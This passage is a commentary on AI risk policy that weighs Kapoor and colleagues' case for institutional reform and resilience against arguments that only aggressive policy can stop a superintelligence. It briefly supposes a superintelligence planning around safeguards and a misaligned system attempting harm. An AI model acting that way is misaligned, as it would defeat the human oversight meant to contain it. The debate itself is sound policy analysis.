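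People who take only AI's power seriously expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI executives in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing AI down. People who take only the obstacles seriously tend to defend existing institutions and want AI to fit around them. Those who take both seriously belong to the "missing quadrant", and Kapoor and colleagues say there are too few of them.

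Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. They would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe, for instance through more testing by computer simulation. Enthusiasts often ignore the delay, and sceptics often treat it as decisive. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

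They also want resilience to become central to managing AI risk, and call it the most neglected defence today. If they are right that it is neglected, extra money for resilience should do a lot of good, but funding is growing. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but had not published a list by November. Coefficient Giving has committed more than $150 million to biosecurity so far this year, up from $65 million in 2025.

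People who prioritize the danger from superintelligence reply that none of this would stop one. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) concludes that only a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can prevent a catastrophe. Backup generators and paper records work against storms and software faults because storms and faults don't adapt. A superintelligence could plan around these measures, and there might be no second attempt. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay appeals to people mainly because they want it to be true. This claim about motives is no better as evidence than the charge that executives talk about superintelligence to sell their products.

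Kapoor and colleagues propose resilience as one of several defences. The objection about adaptation would be strong if they meant resilience to replace alignment or limits on development. Resilience could make a large difference against a misaligned system that is dangerous but makes mistakes, because people might notice a failed attempt and recover from it. An aggressive policy response would also need institutions that can detect violations and enforce the rules, and such institutions need many of the reforms Kapoor and colleagues want. How much these measures would help against superintelligence depends on whether AI stays dangerous but beatable for a long time or goes from manageable to overwhelming within a few months.
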